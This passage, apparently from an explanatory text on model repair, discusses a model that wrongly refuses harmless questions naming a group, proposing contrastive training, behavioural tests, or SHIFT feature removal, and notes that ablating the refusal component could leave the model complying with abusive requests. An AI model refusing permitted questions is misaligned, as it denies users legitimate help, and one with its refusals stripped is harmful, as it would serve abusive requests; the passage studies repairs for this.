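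For the refusing model, the simplest repair is to collect harmless questions that name the group and abusive requests that don't, then train on both. A behavioural test can show whether the repair works on new requests of the same kinds. If the developer can't collect such examples, a method like SHIFT could remove features for the group's name while keeping those for abuse. Ablating the whole refusal component would also stop the false refusals, but the model might then comply with abusive requests.
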